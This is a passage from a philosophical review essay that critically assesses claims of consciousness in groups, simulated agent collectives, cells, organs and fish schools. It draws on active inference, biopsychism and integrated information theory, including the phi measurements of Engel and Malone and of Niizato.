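For Friston, a conscious system must model the results of actions it might take. The group of voters nominally does this, since its fitted model compares sequences of two plays. But the researchers set this length in advance and did not compare it with any other. Such a comparison could not have revealed much in the slot machine task. Playing one machine doesn't limit which machine the group can play next, and there is nothing left to learn, so an agent that looks two plays ahead makes the same choices as one that looks only one play ahead.

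The group's internal workings also give us little reason to ascribe planning to it. Each internal agent compares possible plays, but in its model, its own vote decides which machine to play. No agent's model includes the vote count, and the agent that counts the votes doesn't compare possible futures. So even if the group contains a hundred acts of planning, none of them is about what the group as a whole might do.

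A better test would use a task in which a poor first choice makes a very good second one possible. Suppose each member looked only one step ahead, but the group reliably accepted the early loss for the later gain. A model of the group as an agent that looks two steps ahead would then predict its choices better than a one-step model. That would be some evidence that the group had temporal depth of its own.

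### Two searchers on a ring

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) try to explain how human groups can be more intelligent than their members' abilities would suggest. They simulate two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has to work out its position from a chemical signal that is more likely near food. One senses the signal well and the other very poorly. Each agent has two targets, one of which they share.

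Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the agents with neither, one or both of two social abilities, and ran each of the four versions 180 times. Theory of mind lets the weak agent infer its own position from how its partner moves. Goal alignment makes both agents give up their private targets and pursue the shared one. Theory of mind helped the weak agent but did not seem to improve the whole system's performance. Goal alignment improved the system's performance, though the weak agent did worse than it had with theory of mind. The system did best when the agents had both abilities.

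The "system" here is an odd sort of group. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine many copies of the pair, each on its own ring with its own food. They treat the distribution of all the agents' positions as the system's belief about a wider environment, and a complete run of the simulation as one step of inference. But the pairs never interact with each other. If thirty pairs of pupils, each in a separate room, estimated the height of a tower, a chart of their answers might be very accurate, but it would still be strange to say that the pupils formed a group that believed what the chart showed.

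Kaufmann and colleagues also leave the system's actions undefined, so it can infer but not act. For now, this rules out temporal depth, because a system without actions has no alternatives to compare. They suggest an extension in which the system acts on its environment after each run.

### Footpaths, ecosystems and loose societies

Ramstead and others proposed variational neuroethology, a framework that uses the free energy principle to describe living systems at every scale, from cells to societies and ecosystems. It combines nested Markov blankets with four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops in the individual and what mechanism produces it.

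In 2018, Bruineberg and Hesp objected that the framework might not work above the level of the organism, as did the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer in a separate commentary. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the objection is that social phenomena may be too short-lived and too loosely bounded to have a Markov blanket. The mathematics Ramstead and colleagues used is for systems that have a robust boundary and keep returning to the same states. A protest movement, for example, may have no such boundary and may not return to the same states.

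Ramstead and colleagues accept that variational neuroethology had not explained how to identify systems at these scales. They reply that a Markov blanket need not be a physical wall. The soldiers in a battalion belong to one system however far apart they are, and researchers can find a blanket using only a table of what influences what. They add that the environment can supply the stability that a group lacks. People who keep cutting across the corner of a park wear a path in the grass, which guides later walkers who have never met them.

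They then treat the niche itself, the part of the environment that organisms have altered, as a system with a blanket. The worn path is among its internal states. The niche "senses" people when they walk on the grass and "acts" on them by offering a way across. In this sense, the path models the walkers' habits. Grass does this better than concrete because feet change it more easily. Changes caused by a volcano don't count, since they carry no information about the organisms. The "sentient systems" in the paper's title are systems with sensory states, so the claim is about responsiveness and does not imply that a park feels anything.

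The point about walls is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A table of influences always contains some blanket, even if that blanket includes nearly everything, and the modeller still has to choose the number of internal states, as in Friston's 2013 simulation. Showing that a society has a lasting boundary would require measurements of a society over time, and Ramstead and colleagues offer none. The example of the path has a different weakness, because the path lasts but the group of walkers doesn't. Ramstead and colleagues could reply that a body also outlasts most of its cells, but the cells in a body interact constantly, whereas most of the walkers never meet.

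Ramstead and colleagues also argue that a niche must appear to learn about its inhabitants, because every system in it with a blanket minimises its own free energy. This does not follow. If everyone in a burning theatre takes the quickest route to the nearest exit, the crowd may jam the doors and get out slowly. The weak agent on the ring is a milder example, since it did better with theory of mind but the system did not.

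Human groups also overlap. Kaufmann and colleagues describe people's statistical boundaries as transient, distributed and multiple. A woman who is a receptionist at a firm, the treasurer of a choir and a citizen of a country can belong to three Markov blankets at once. If each blanket enclosed a subject of experience, she would be part of three larger minds, which few people would accept just from data about what influences what.

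### From agency to experience

None of these problems rules out group agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as an agent if we can predict its behaviour by viewing it as rational and goal-directed. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. The citizens had different preferences about their country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed these preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results with a simpler model of only five agents, one for each country.

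When each country used median voting, the simpler model's errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that predicted no change. The model did slightly better under a scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others. But when a randomly selected citizen decided for everyone, the model's errors were 9% larger than the baseline's. Whether a country counts as an agent by this test therefore depends on its voting rule.

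The test used by Jørgensen and colleagues, like the one with the slot machines, relies on what a group does. A single indecisive gambler could produce the same record of plays as a hundred voters, and the fitted model would be the same for both. If experience depends at all on what happens inside a system, as critics of functionalism have argued using the nation of China thought experiment, we cannot tell from such a record whether the group feels anything. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that predictable, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency, nor do they make the implausible suggestion that a country would begin to feel things if it replaced random dictators with median voting.

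Psychologists fit the same kind of model to people's choices, but we already believed that people have feelings, because we have them ourselves and other people are like us in a great many ways. A group that gambles like a person is like us in only one of those ways. List, who accepts group agents but doubts that they have experiences, could accept the fitted model without changing his mind.

### Hohwy on a population linked by phones

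A committed functionalist will say that a group has a mind if its internal organisation is also right. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy considers what this would mean under the free energy principle. In his version of Block's thought experiment, everyone on Earth has a mobile phone and instructions about whom to call and when. Hohwy thinks a defender of the principle could hardly deny that this population was a mind if the callers passed messages through a hierarchy as the equations describe, the network received input from hidden causes, and some of its members acted on the world.

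Ordinary phone users do not meet these conditions. According to the theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send prediction errors back up. Phone users aren't organised this way, so Hohwy's conclusion gives us no reason to think that existing phone networks are minds.

Hohwy calls his reading of the principle "biofunctionalism" because the basic role is that of a creature keeping itself within a limited set of states for some time. The phone network probably would not play this role. It would last only as long as people chose to follow their instructions, and its messages would do nothing to feed them or keep them at their phones. A colony of harvester ants, which gathers its own food, fits the description much better.

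Biofunctionalism also attributes Bayesian inference to bacteria such as *E. coli*. Hohwy admits that it is still hard to say which of the many systems that infer are also conscious. Someone could therefore agree that the phone network would be a mind, in the sense that it would infer and act, but deny that it would feel anything.

### A conscious collective of machines

*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) concerns the hypothesis, promoted by Joscha Bach and his collaborators, that any computational system with the right functional organisation could be conscious, including a machine. In particular, the system would have to perceive that it was perceiving. Fitz suggests that this happens among many predictive agents, rather than in a single model, when they communicate and arrive at a shared model of the world that includes themselves.

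Fitz proposes to study this in the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which simple rules determine each cell's next colour. Some patterns persist, such as "gliders", which move across the grid. Small neural networks would each observe one region, predict what happens there next and send messages to their neighbours. The messages would be too short to convey everything a network had computed. Fitz considers this limit essential, because networks with full access to one another would not need to develop a common language or model one another's predictions.

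Researchers would then use four measures to look for a collective self-model: how much the parts depend on one another, what proportion of predictions refer to other predictions, how long patterns of activity last, and how strongly changes in the system's representations affect what it does next. Fitz also proposes a geometrical measure. If three agents understand each other in pairs but have no understanding that all three share, they form an empty triangle in a diagram, which fills in when they reach a shared understanding. Fitz suggests that a system with fewer holes of this kind is more conscious.

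Despite the title, Fitz reports no experiments and describes the paper as an outline of a long-term research programme. The geometrical measure has a problem. A single agent corresponds to a single point, which has no holes, so a lone network with no communication would score as well as a perfectly unified collective. Fitz could require a minimum number of agents or also use the other measures.

A successful experiment would show that the collective represents itself. A well-run committee also represents itself, since its members share an understanding of who they are, what they expect of one another and what they have decided, and they revise it at every meeting. The hypothesis implies that a self-model of the right kind is enough for consciousness. Finding such a model among the networks would not test that implication, because the experiment has no independent way to tell whether the collective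 feels anything.

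## Evidence from cells, tissues and organisms without brains

Unlike simulated agents, whose abilities modellers choose, real cells have often surprised biologists with what they can do. Some organisms without neurons can learn, and some tissues can rebuild body parts from very unusual starting points. A few researchers think these findings mean we should take seriously the idea that cells and organs feel something.

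### Slime moulds, peas, bacteria and salamanders

The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps towards food. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, argue that such organisms respond much as animals do, although they have no neurons. One experiment they cite, by Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, tested for habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops responding to something harmless. The slime moulds had to cross a bridge of gel to reach food. When the gel contained quinine or caffeine, which are bitter but were harmless at those doses, they at first crossed much more slowly than slime moulds on a plain bridge. After several days of practice, they were about as fast. Slime moulds used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not just lost their sensitivity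 to anything bitter. Their reluctance returned after two days without the substance.

The evidence that plants learn by association is much weaker. In 2016, Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes and trained them for three days with a fan that signalled where light would appear. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the breeze, and for others from the opposite arm. When tested with only the fan running, trained seedlings tended to grow towards the arm where the fan signalled light. The fan made no difference to untrained seedlings. But as the philosopher Evan Thompson notes in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), a later study failed to replicate this result. That study used more plants and a blinded analysis.

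Bacteria find food by alternating between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. They keep going while the concentration of a nutrient rises and tumble when it falls, so they drift towards the source. They detect these changes by comparing the present concentration with the recent past, which requires a very short memory. Macnab and Koshland showed this in 1972 by abruptly changing the concentration everywhere at once, so that a bacterium could not respond by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. The bacteria still swam straighter after an increase and tumbled more after a decrease.

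In the conference talk *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, Levin describes problem-solving in tissues. A tail grafted onto the flank of an axolotl, a salamander that can regrow lost limbs, gradually turns into a limb. Even the cells at its tip become fingers, although they are still at the end of a tail. Levin infers that the cells have a collective goal, a correct body shape, and work to reduce the difference from it. Testing this would also require grafting a tail back into its usual place, to see whether surgery alone causes remodelling. Grafts next to other kinds of tissue would help show whether the tail is responding to its neighbours or to a plan of the whole body.

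Levin's other example is the formation of small tubes in the kidney. A ring of 8 to 10 cells normally forms each tube. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the tube. A fixed sequence of steps would not explain how the cells reached the same shape by a different mechanism.

### Looking for the brain's features elsewhere

Nicolas Rouleau, a neuroscientist, and Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, apply such findings to theories of consciousness in *Brains and Where Else?* (2025). They ask what in each popular theory singles out the brain. If a theory links consciousness to a pattern of neural activity, researchers can describe that pattern without mentioning neurons and look for it in other tissues. Rouleau and Levin find that, when described this way, most of the theories involve very similar operations and little in them restricts consciousness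 to brains. They attribute the usual focus on brains mainly to convention and limited imagination.

Levin's laboratory has a tool that edits the abstracts of neuroscience papers, replacing "neuron" with "cell" and milliseconds with minutes or hours. With a few more changes, the abstract reads like developmental biology. The similarity has a physical basis, because most cells in the body have ion channels and electrical connections to their neighbours, as neurons do.

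SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) reports that Rouleau and Levin extend their argument to the liver. Levin defends this in his essay *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*. We cannot observe other people's experiences, so we infer that they are conscious from evidence such as their behaviour, their evolutionary relation to us and the workings of their cells. Levin thinks the same kinds of evidence apply to our organs. He answers the objection that we don't feel our livers being conscious by saying that we don't feel him being conscious either.

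This reply is correct, but it only removes an objection. Other people resemble us in almost every way that could matter, including having a brain, whereas a liver shares our cells and ancestry but very little of our behaviour. A blow to the head or an anaesthetic can interrupt our experiences by affecting the brain. Liver failure can also cause confusion, but it does so by letting toxins reach the brain.

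SelfAwarePatterns objects that theorists of consciousness take a good deal for granted, including a body with senses and abilities such as memory and imagination. A local computer network might share information in roughly the way a theory requires and still lack nearly everything else. It is reasonable to insist on this background because researchers developed many of these theories by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people. The theories therefore identify what makes the difference when the rest of a brain is already in place, which may not be enough to produce consciousness without it.

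Rouleau and Levin could fairly ask what else a system needs to be conscious. If a theorist requires too much, many animals won't qualify. SelfAwarePatterns accepts that a definition broad enough to include all animals would probably include many other things.

### Two theories applied to the gut

*Gut consciousness* (Hasler, 2026) does a similar exercise in detail for the gut. The gut has about 400 to 600 million neurons, so it is an easier case than the liver. A piece of intestine cut off from the brain and spinal cord still produces coordinated contractions.

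Hasler first considers integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure is more than the sum of its parts. The gut's neurons are densely connected and constrain one another, which suggests substantial integration, although nobody has measured it. But the theory implies that two overlapping systems cannot both be conscious. If the gut and the brain form one integrated system, the gut contributes to the person's experience and has none of its own. The gut's several hundred million neurons are linked to the brain by only about 100,000 fibres of the vagus nerve and a similarly sparse connection through the spine. This link is far narrower than any between two areas of the cortex, but nobody knows whether it is narrow enough to make the gut a separate system.

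The gut fits global workspace theory less well. In this theory, pieces of information compete for a limited space, and the winner is suddenly amplified and broadcast to processes throughout the system. During digestion, the gut combines information about nutrients, acidity, stretching and immune signals over several hours. Hasler compares this to a clearing house, where information comes together without competing. The giant contraction that precedes vomiting is a better candidate for sudden amplification, since it stops other movements along much of the small intestine and changes secretion and blood flow within seconds. Researchers would still have to show that it involves competition and broadcasting.

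Hasler does not extend the hypothesis to the liver or kidneys, which have no comparable population of neurons. The same method can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on how much of the brain's organisation one considers essential. He also separates the claim that the gut contributes to a person's experience from the claim that the gut has experiences the person does not share. He thinks most of the evidence bears on the first claim and that the second still has to be tested.

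### Prediction and control

Levin thinks the right question about consciousness is "what kind and how much". Everyone began as a single cell, and he knows of no point in development when a mind suddenly appears. He therefore treats continuity as the null hypothesis and puts the burden of proof on those who believe in a sharp boundary. One can reply, as with the older argument from continuity, that an ability may develop gradually from nothing.

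Levin wants experiments to determine how widely we should apply the concepts of behavioural science. Rouleau and Levin suggest taking a system's perceptions, memories and beliefs seriously when doing so is the most effective way to predict and control it. Researchers in Levin's laboratory record voltages across the cells of frog embryos and alter these voltages by opening or closing ion channels. They hope to change what a tissue builds without directing every cell. If the best way to do this is to change a stored pattern that the tissue then works towards, it is useful to say that the tissue has a goal.

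But success of this kind is evidence of competence, not experience. It can be useful to treat a thermostat as if it wanted a certain temperature, but that doesn't mean the thermostat feels cold. An observer can also predict someone's behaviour perfectly and miss what the person feels. For example, someone with a headache who lies still and says nothing may behave just like someone who is resting.

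Rouleau and Levin accept that nobody can measure experience directly, but they point out that this is also true of animals and other people. They want scientists to apply the same standards to every system, and they complain that biologists call a change in behaviour "learning" in animals but mere "adaptation" in slime moulds, even when they measure no difference. This is a fair complaint about learning, which we can define by how a system's responses change with its history. But Rouleau and Levin define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, and two systems with the same responses could differ in that capacity.

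Levin also reports that networks of chemicals can undergo Pavlovian conditioning just because of how the chemicals switch one another on and off. Either such a network has some experience, or this kind of learning is poor evidence of experience. Levin would accept the first option, since he thinks consciousness goes "all the way down". His reasons are partly metaphysical. In his essay, he suggests that minds are patterns in a non-physical realm, like mathematical truths, and that they enter the physical world through bodies. He acknowledges that this is a form of dualism. He also says he makes no strong claims about consciousness, because it does not yet have much effect on his experiments.

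### Whether all living things feel

Biopsychists believe that every living thing has feelings, whatever its competence. Thompson asks whether this follows from enactivism, with its emphasis on how organisms maintain themselves. By "sentience" he means the capacity to feel, which includes finding things pleasant or unpleasant, and not mere responsiveness. He sets out the argument roughly as follows:

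1. If a system continually has to maintain itself, and can regulate its states to avoid falling apart, then it responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. A living cell is the simplest system of this kind made of molecules.
3. Responding to things as good or bad involves being attracted or repelled by them, with corresponding pleasant or unpleasant feelings.
4. So feelings are necessary for responding in this way.
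5. So all living things have feelings.

Thompson finds the third step doubtful. A toxin is bad for a bacterium because it threatens the bacterium's survival, and the bacterium swims away. It does not follow that the toxin feels bad to the bacterium, and we don't need to posit feelings to explain its movements if we can explain them without feelings. Similarly, when you run low on iron, your liver makes less of a hormone that limits how much iron you absorb. This is good for you, but you don't feel the adjustment. A biopsychist could say that the liver feels it, but would need evidence beyond the adjustment itself.

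Thompson also notes that insect colonies and immune systems may maintain themselves in the way the first step requires, though we do not usually think of them as feeling anything. Anyone who uses the argument to show that bacteria have feelings must therefore accept that ant colonies have them too, or find a feature that bacteria have and colonies lack.

Thompson takes another possible argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only a living being can recognise life. On this view, physics and chemistry alone would not reveal that a bacterium has purposes, so we rely on our own experience of being alive, which includes feeling. But we may need our own experience to understand a bacterium even if it has none, and Thompson accepts that the argument does not answer the scientific question of whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant.

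Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue more directly that cells could not behave so flexibly without feelings. They add that anaesthetics make some single-celled organisms unresponsive, as they do people. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, and a drug that disrupts a cell's signalling could stop the cell from responding whether or not the cell felt anything. Reber and Baluška also think that the cells in your body keep their own feelings while contributing to yours. If so, you are a conscious whole with trillions of conscious parts, contrary to anti-nesting principles.

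Thompson concludes that neither the enactive case for biopsychism nor the case for restricting feeling to animals is conclusive.

### The same abilities without awareness

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka point out that humans can do many of the things bacteria do without being conscious of doing them. For example, we constantly make small adjustments to our posture without noticing. Thompson replies that these adjustments occur in conscious beings and may depend on their consciousness, so we cannot infer that a bacterium's movements are unconscious too. That is a good reply to anyone who claims to have shown that bacteria feel nothing, but it does not make bacteria's behaviour good evidence of feeling.

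Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a more demanding test, called unlimited associative learning. An animal passes if it can learn about new combinations of stimuli, connect events separated in time, build chains of associations and revise them when circumstances change. A honeybee might learn that an unfamiliar colour and scent together predict sugar, then learn that another signal predicts that combination. Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in most vertebrates, some insects, and octopuses and their relatives. Passing the test counts as evidence of consciousness, but an organism that fails it might still feel something.

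Thompson argues that we cannot fully validate such a test, because nobody knows independently which organisms are conscious. People's prior impressions therefore affect their conclusions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considered the question while writing a book on animal minds, and decided from what bacteria do that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who remembers the biologist Lynn Margulis showing him films of bacteria, readily sees feeling in them.

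### What could count as evidence

Experiments on people could still make some behaviour better evidence of experience. Researchers could present signals too briefly for people to notice and see which kinds of learning still occur. Thompson knows of no experiment in which people or animals have shown unlimited associative learning with signals they were not conscious of. If repeated attempts to find such learning failed, and a slime mould then passed the full test for it, this would be some evidence that the slime mould had experiences, though its learning might work quite differently from ours. If people could pass without awareness, or if a simple network of chemicals could pass, the slime mould's success would be much weaker evidence.

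Hasler suggests looking for signs of distress in the gut that differ from what the person feels, or that continue when the person's experience has stopped. Such signs would show that the gut can evaluate its condition independently of the person, but it might do so without feeling anything.

Evidence that something lacks experience is harder to find. A complete chemical explanation of how a bacterium steers would remove one reason for believing that it feels anything, but would not show that it feels nothing, just as a complete neural explanation of human behaviour would not show that people feel nothing. Stronger evidence would come from a well-supported theory that identified something necessary for experience. If experience required coordinated activity across large networks of neurons, slime moulds and livers would not have it. But we would need a reason to think that what is necessary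 in animals with brains is necessary in everything else.

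## Integrated information measured in groups

Integrated information theory aims to cover every physical system, so its supporters need no separate argument to extend it from brains to slime moulds or companies. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published the first version in 2004. He starts with experience and works out what a physical system would need in order to have it. Every experience is one of a vast number you might have had, and it is a single whole. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, illustrate this unity with a red triangle. Seeing one is more than seeing a colourless triangle plus a shapeless patch of red. Tononi infers that a conscious system must have many possible states and parts that depend on one another. The theory's measure, phi, combines both features in one number, which one could in principle calculate for a brain,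 an ant colony or a bank.

### Phi for two people

Suppose Ann and Ben each speak if and only if the other was speaking a moment before. The pair has four possible states: both speak, neither speaks, only Ann speaks or only Ben speaks. If all four are equally likely, learning the current state gives you 2 bits of information. (One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) The current state also determines the next one, so it carries 2 bits of information about the next state.

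Whether Ann is speaking now doesn't help predict whether she will speak next, because that depends on Ben, and Ben's next state likewise depends on Ann. Taken separately, they carry no information about their own next states, so phi is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If Ann and Ben ignored each other and kept doing what they were doing, the pair would still carry 2 bits, but each person would account for one of them, so phi would be zero.

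A larger group can be cut in many ways, and phi is the information lost in the least damaging cut. Suppose Cal joins Ann and Ben but ignores them, and keeps talking or stays silent as before. The three carry 3 bits, of which cutting Ann off would lose 2. Cutting Cal off loses nothing, so the trio has a phi of zero, although Ann and Ben together still have a phi of 2. *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* uses a measure of this kind, averaged over a system's states.

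Later versions of the theory also consider the direction of influence. Suppose Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to speak, and Ben speaks whenever Ann has just spoken. The calculation above gives 1 bit. But in version 3.0, each cut removes influence in only one direction. Ben has no influence on Ann, so removing it changes nothing and phi is zero. By this standard, a lecturer who never responds to the audience does not form an integrated system with it, however closely people listen.

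### The exclusion rule

Ann's brain has a phi of its own, as do many parts of it, and so may the pair that she forms with Ben. According to the theory, these overlapping systems cannot all be conscious. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that a system is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of every other system that overlaps with it. (The current version, 4.0, uses one quantity to decide which systems are conscious and another to measure how much consciousness each has. The exclusion rule uses the first.)

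The rule is an anti-nesting principle, so a group can be conscious only if its members are not. Ann and Ben could form a conscious pair only if the pair had a higher phi than either of their brains, and then neither Ann nor Ben would be conscious. This is unlikely in an ordinary conversation, because the neurons in a brain interact far more densely than two speakers do. For a similar reason, List doubted that organisations have experiences. But if surgeons joined the two brains with more and more artificial nerve fibres, the phi of the pair might eventually overtake that of each brain. One extra fibre could then end two people's experiences and begin those of a single new subject, although hardly anything had changed in either brain.

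Your consciousness would therefore depend partly on what lies outside you. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this conflicts with one of the theory's axioms, that an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom makes experience independent of any outside observer's point of view, but not of outside matter. This reply answers the charge of contradiction but gives no reason to accept the rule. They find exclusion reasonable but admit that it is the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. Introspection could hardly support it, since you would not notice if a larger system that included your brain had experiences too.

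For a colony of harvester ants, the rule means that either the ants or the colony may feel hungry, but not both. By contrast, *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* notes that a Markov blanket at one scale does not prevent others from existing inside or around it. A theorist who starts from blankets can allow both an ant and its colony to be conscious, provided each meets whatever further condition the theorist sets.

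### Work groups, Wikipedia editors and internet traffic

Calculating phi exactly requires knowing the probability that a system will pass from any one state to any other. Nobody knows these probabilities for a human group, so Engel and Malone, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used two formulas by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth that estimate them from observed behaviour.

In their first study, 68 groups of four people worked on tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving puzzles from an intelligence test and copying text into a shared document. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. The researchers recorded only who was communicating at each moment, and used this to calculate what Barrett and Seth call "empirical phi". For the groups that talked, they compared each state with the state 2 seconds later, because phi was highest at that delay. Groups with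 a higher phi tended to do better across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.29, or about 8% of the variation.

The second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles. An editor counted as active when making an edit, and the researchers examined the weeks before each article's quality rating changed. Groups editing better articles generally had higher phi, even after the researchers allowed for the number of editors and how often they edited. These groups were too large for empirical phi, so Engel and Malone used "auto-regressive phi", which needs less data. They also separated every editor from every other instead of looking for the least damaging cut. In groups of up to 14 editors, where they could try both methods, the results correlated at 0.83.

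They applied the same formula and the same kind of cut to internet traffic recorded at one site in San Jose over six years. About every six months, they took one minute of data and drew samples of 100 machines from the hundreds of thousands sending messages. Phi rose over time when they chose machines that had been in contact with one another, but not when they chose machines entirely at random. They also adjusted for a hardware upgrade at the site, which had lowered the values.

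Engel and Malone interpret phi as a possible measure of collaboration and do not claim that any of these groups was conscious. They add that simpler measures might predict performance just as well. A group whose members listen and respond to each other will probably do better than one whose members don't, so we can explain the correlation without supposing that the group feels anything.

### Schools of two to five fish

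Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, used the formulas from version 3.0 of the theory. They filmed young ayu, a Japanese river fish, in a shallow tank 3 metres square, and analysed 13 recordings of 10 to 15 minutes, each showing two to five fish. They counted a fish as "on" when another fish was within a set distance and inside its field of view. Since nobody knows what distance or field of view matters to the fish, they tried many combinations.

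The effect of a blind spot changed abruptly between groups of three fish and groups of four. The table compares the average phi for a 324-degree field of view, which leaves a blind spot behind the fish, with the average for a full circle.

| Fish in the school | Average phi with a blind spot | Average phi without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.124 |
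| 5 | 1.470 | 0.391 |

Two better-known measures of shared information did not show this reversal. Niizato and colleagues link the reversal to leadership. In schools of four or five fish with this blind spot, when only one fish was "off", it was the front fish 94% of the time. The least damaging cut usually separated that fish from the rest. But the front fish's companions are behind it, in its blind spot, so it will often be "off" whether or not they are following it.

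The researchers also took a shortcut that could affect the comparison. They considered only cuts that separate one fish from the others. A school of two or three has no other cuts, but a school of four can also be split into two pairs. The shortcut can therefore overstate phi only in schools of four or more, which is where the change appears. It probably doesn't fully explain the change, because the researchers also used it for simulated schools, which show no such change in their results (although one sentence in their discussion says the opposite).

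When the researchers programmed the simulated fish to ignore one another, phi was still above zero, and it increased with the size of the school. One reason is the on-off coding. If one fish is close to a second, the second is also close to the first, so with a full field of view both are coded as on even if neither responds to the other. A positive phi in such data does not by itself show that the fish interact, let alone that the school has experiences.

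In a follow-up, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis*, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) examined time steps from about 0.04 seconds to 1 second and interpreted phi as a school's "group integrity". They distinguished four types of school, which they call chasing, fission–fusion, leadership and interactive. The differences were clearest near the fish's reaction time and seemed to shrink over longer steps.

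Exact calculations with version 3.0 of integrated information theory become impractical beyond seven or eight elements. Niizato later used the theory to study a school of ten fish. The University of Tsukuba's *Optimal Decision-Making in an Ayu Fish School via a Flexible System* reports that some subgroups overreacted to their surroundings while others responded less, and that together they kept the school flexible. The study compared how flexibly every subgroup responded but did not assess which subgroup was conscious.

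### Why these numbers cannot apply the exclusion rule

Barrett and colleagues distinguish an approximation from a proxy. Newton's theory approximates the path that Einstein's theory predicts for a rocket, and physicists can calculate how large the error might be. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no exact formula connects the two.

Engel and Malone's measures are proxies for phi, and the example of Ann and Ben shows how inaccurate a proxy can be. Suppose we start recording when only Ann is speaking. She and Ben then take turns, so only two of the four states occur. The pair's present state gives 1 bit about its next state. But each person's state alone also gives 1 bit about that person's next state, since each speaks whenever they have just been silent. Empirical phi is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The theory's calculation gave 2 bits for the same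 people following the same rule, because it treated all four states as equally likely, including the two that never occurred.

When Engel and Malone calculated auto-regressive phi, the formula at first gave no result or an impossible one in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and two-thirds of the internet cases. They then removed the members whose activity varied least and tried again.

Applying the exclusion rule requires comparing the group's phi with that of each member's brain. These studies treat each person or fish as a single switch, either on or off. A switch has no parts to cut, so the data give no phi for a member's brain to compare with the group's. Niizato and colleagues used the theory's own formulas for the fish, but they calculated phi for a model of up to five switches, and a real fish is far more complicated than a switch. Measuring brains with a proxy as well would not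 solve the problem, because the proxy might rank the brain and the group in the wrong order. Barrett and colleagues report that different proxies often moved in opposite directions after the same change to a simple model.

Phi itself is not well defined for brains or most other real systems. Calculating it requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone, but in a system with memory, this probability varies with what we assume about the past. For example, if Ann tends to stop after talking for a while, whether she speaks next depends partly on how long she has been talking. Real systems generally have this kind of memory under at least some divisions into parts and moments, and the theory requires us to compare all possible divisions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has calculated phi for a realistic model of any physical system. We therefore cannot say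 whether a company or its chief executive has the higher phi.

### Panpsychism and testability

Critics often object that the theory implies panpsychism. In 2025, a group writing as "IIT-Concerned" repeated this objection in an article on what makes a theory of consciousness unscientific. Barrett and colleagues accept that the theory implies a kind of panpsychism, although it does not assume one. On their account, conscious systems fill space and time without gaps or overlaps, so every piece of matter belongs to exactly one of them at any moment. Most of these systems have almost no experience, and Tononi and his collaborators call them "ontological dust".

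Barrett and colleagues do not think this counts against the theory. They argue that every position on consciousness looks implausible when examined closely, including the materialist view that experience arises from matter that feels nothing. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the theory just because it sounds strange, but it gives no reason to think the dust is conscious. They also suggest people who dislike the label could call the dust "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for more complex cases. The new label would not settle whether there is anything it is like to be a speck of dust.

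The theory gives a more definite answer about groups than most kinds of panpsychism. A panpsychist who believes in conscious particles still has to explain when they combine into a conscious whole. Under the exclusion rule, conscious systems never combine, because a larger system that becomes conscious replaces the smaller ones. So a crowd can be made entirely of matter that belongs to conscious systems and still have no experience of its own.

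In another well-known objection, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates can have as high a phi as one likes, even when every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues answer that a high phi need not mean a rich experience. According to the theory, the inactive grid would experience only an empty space, and this experience would never change. Their answer makes the result less absurd, but a critic can still find it incredible that the grid experiences anything.

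The charge that the theory is untestable is partly right, but experiments have supported some of the ideas behind it. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is varied and widespread in people who are awake, but simple and local in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used a measure of this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that the results also fit weaker versions of the theory, and arguably rival theories. A large experiment compared the theory with global workspace theory, but it tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises and did not measure integrated information. Another project is designed to test the distinctive prediction that experience changes if researchers disable neurons that were already inactive.

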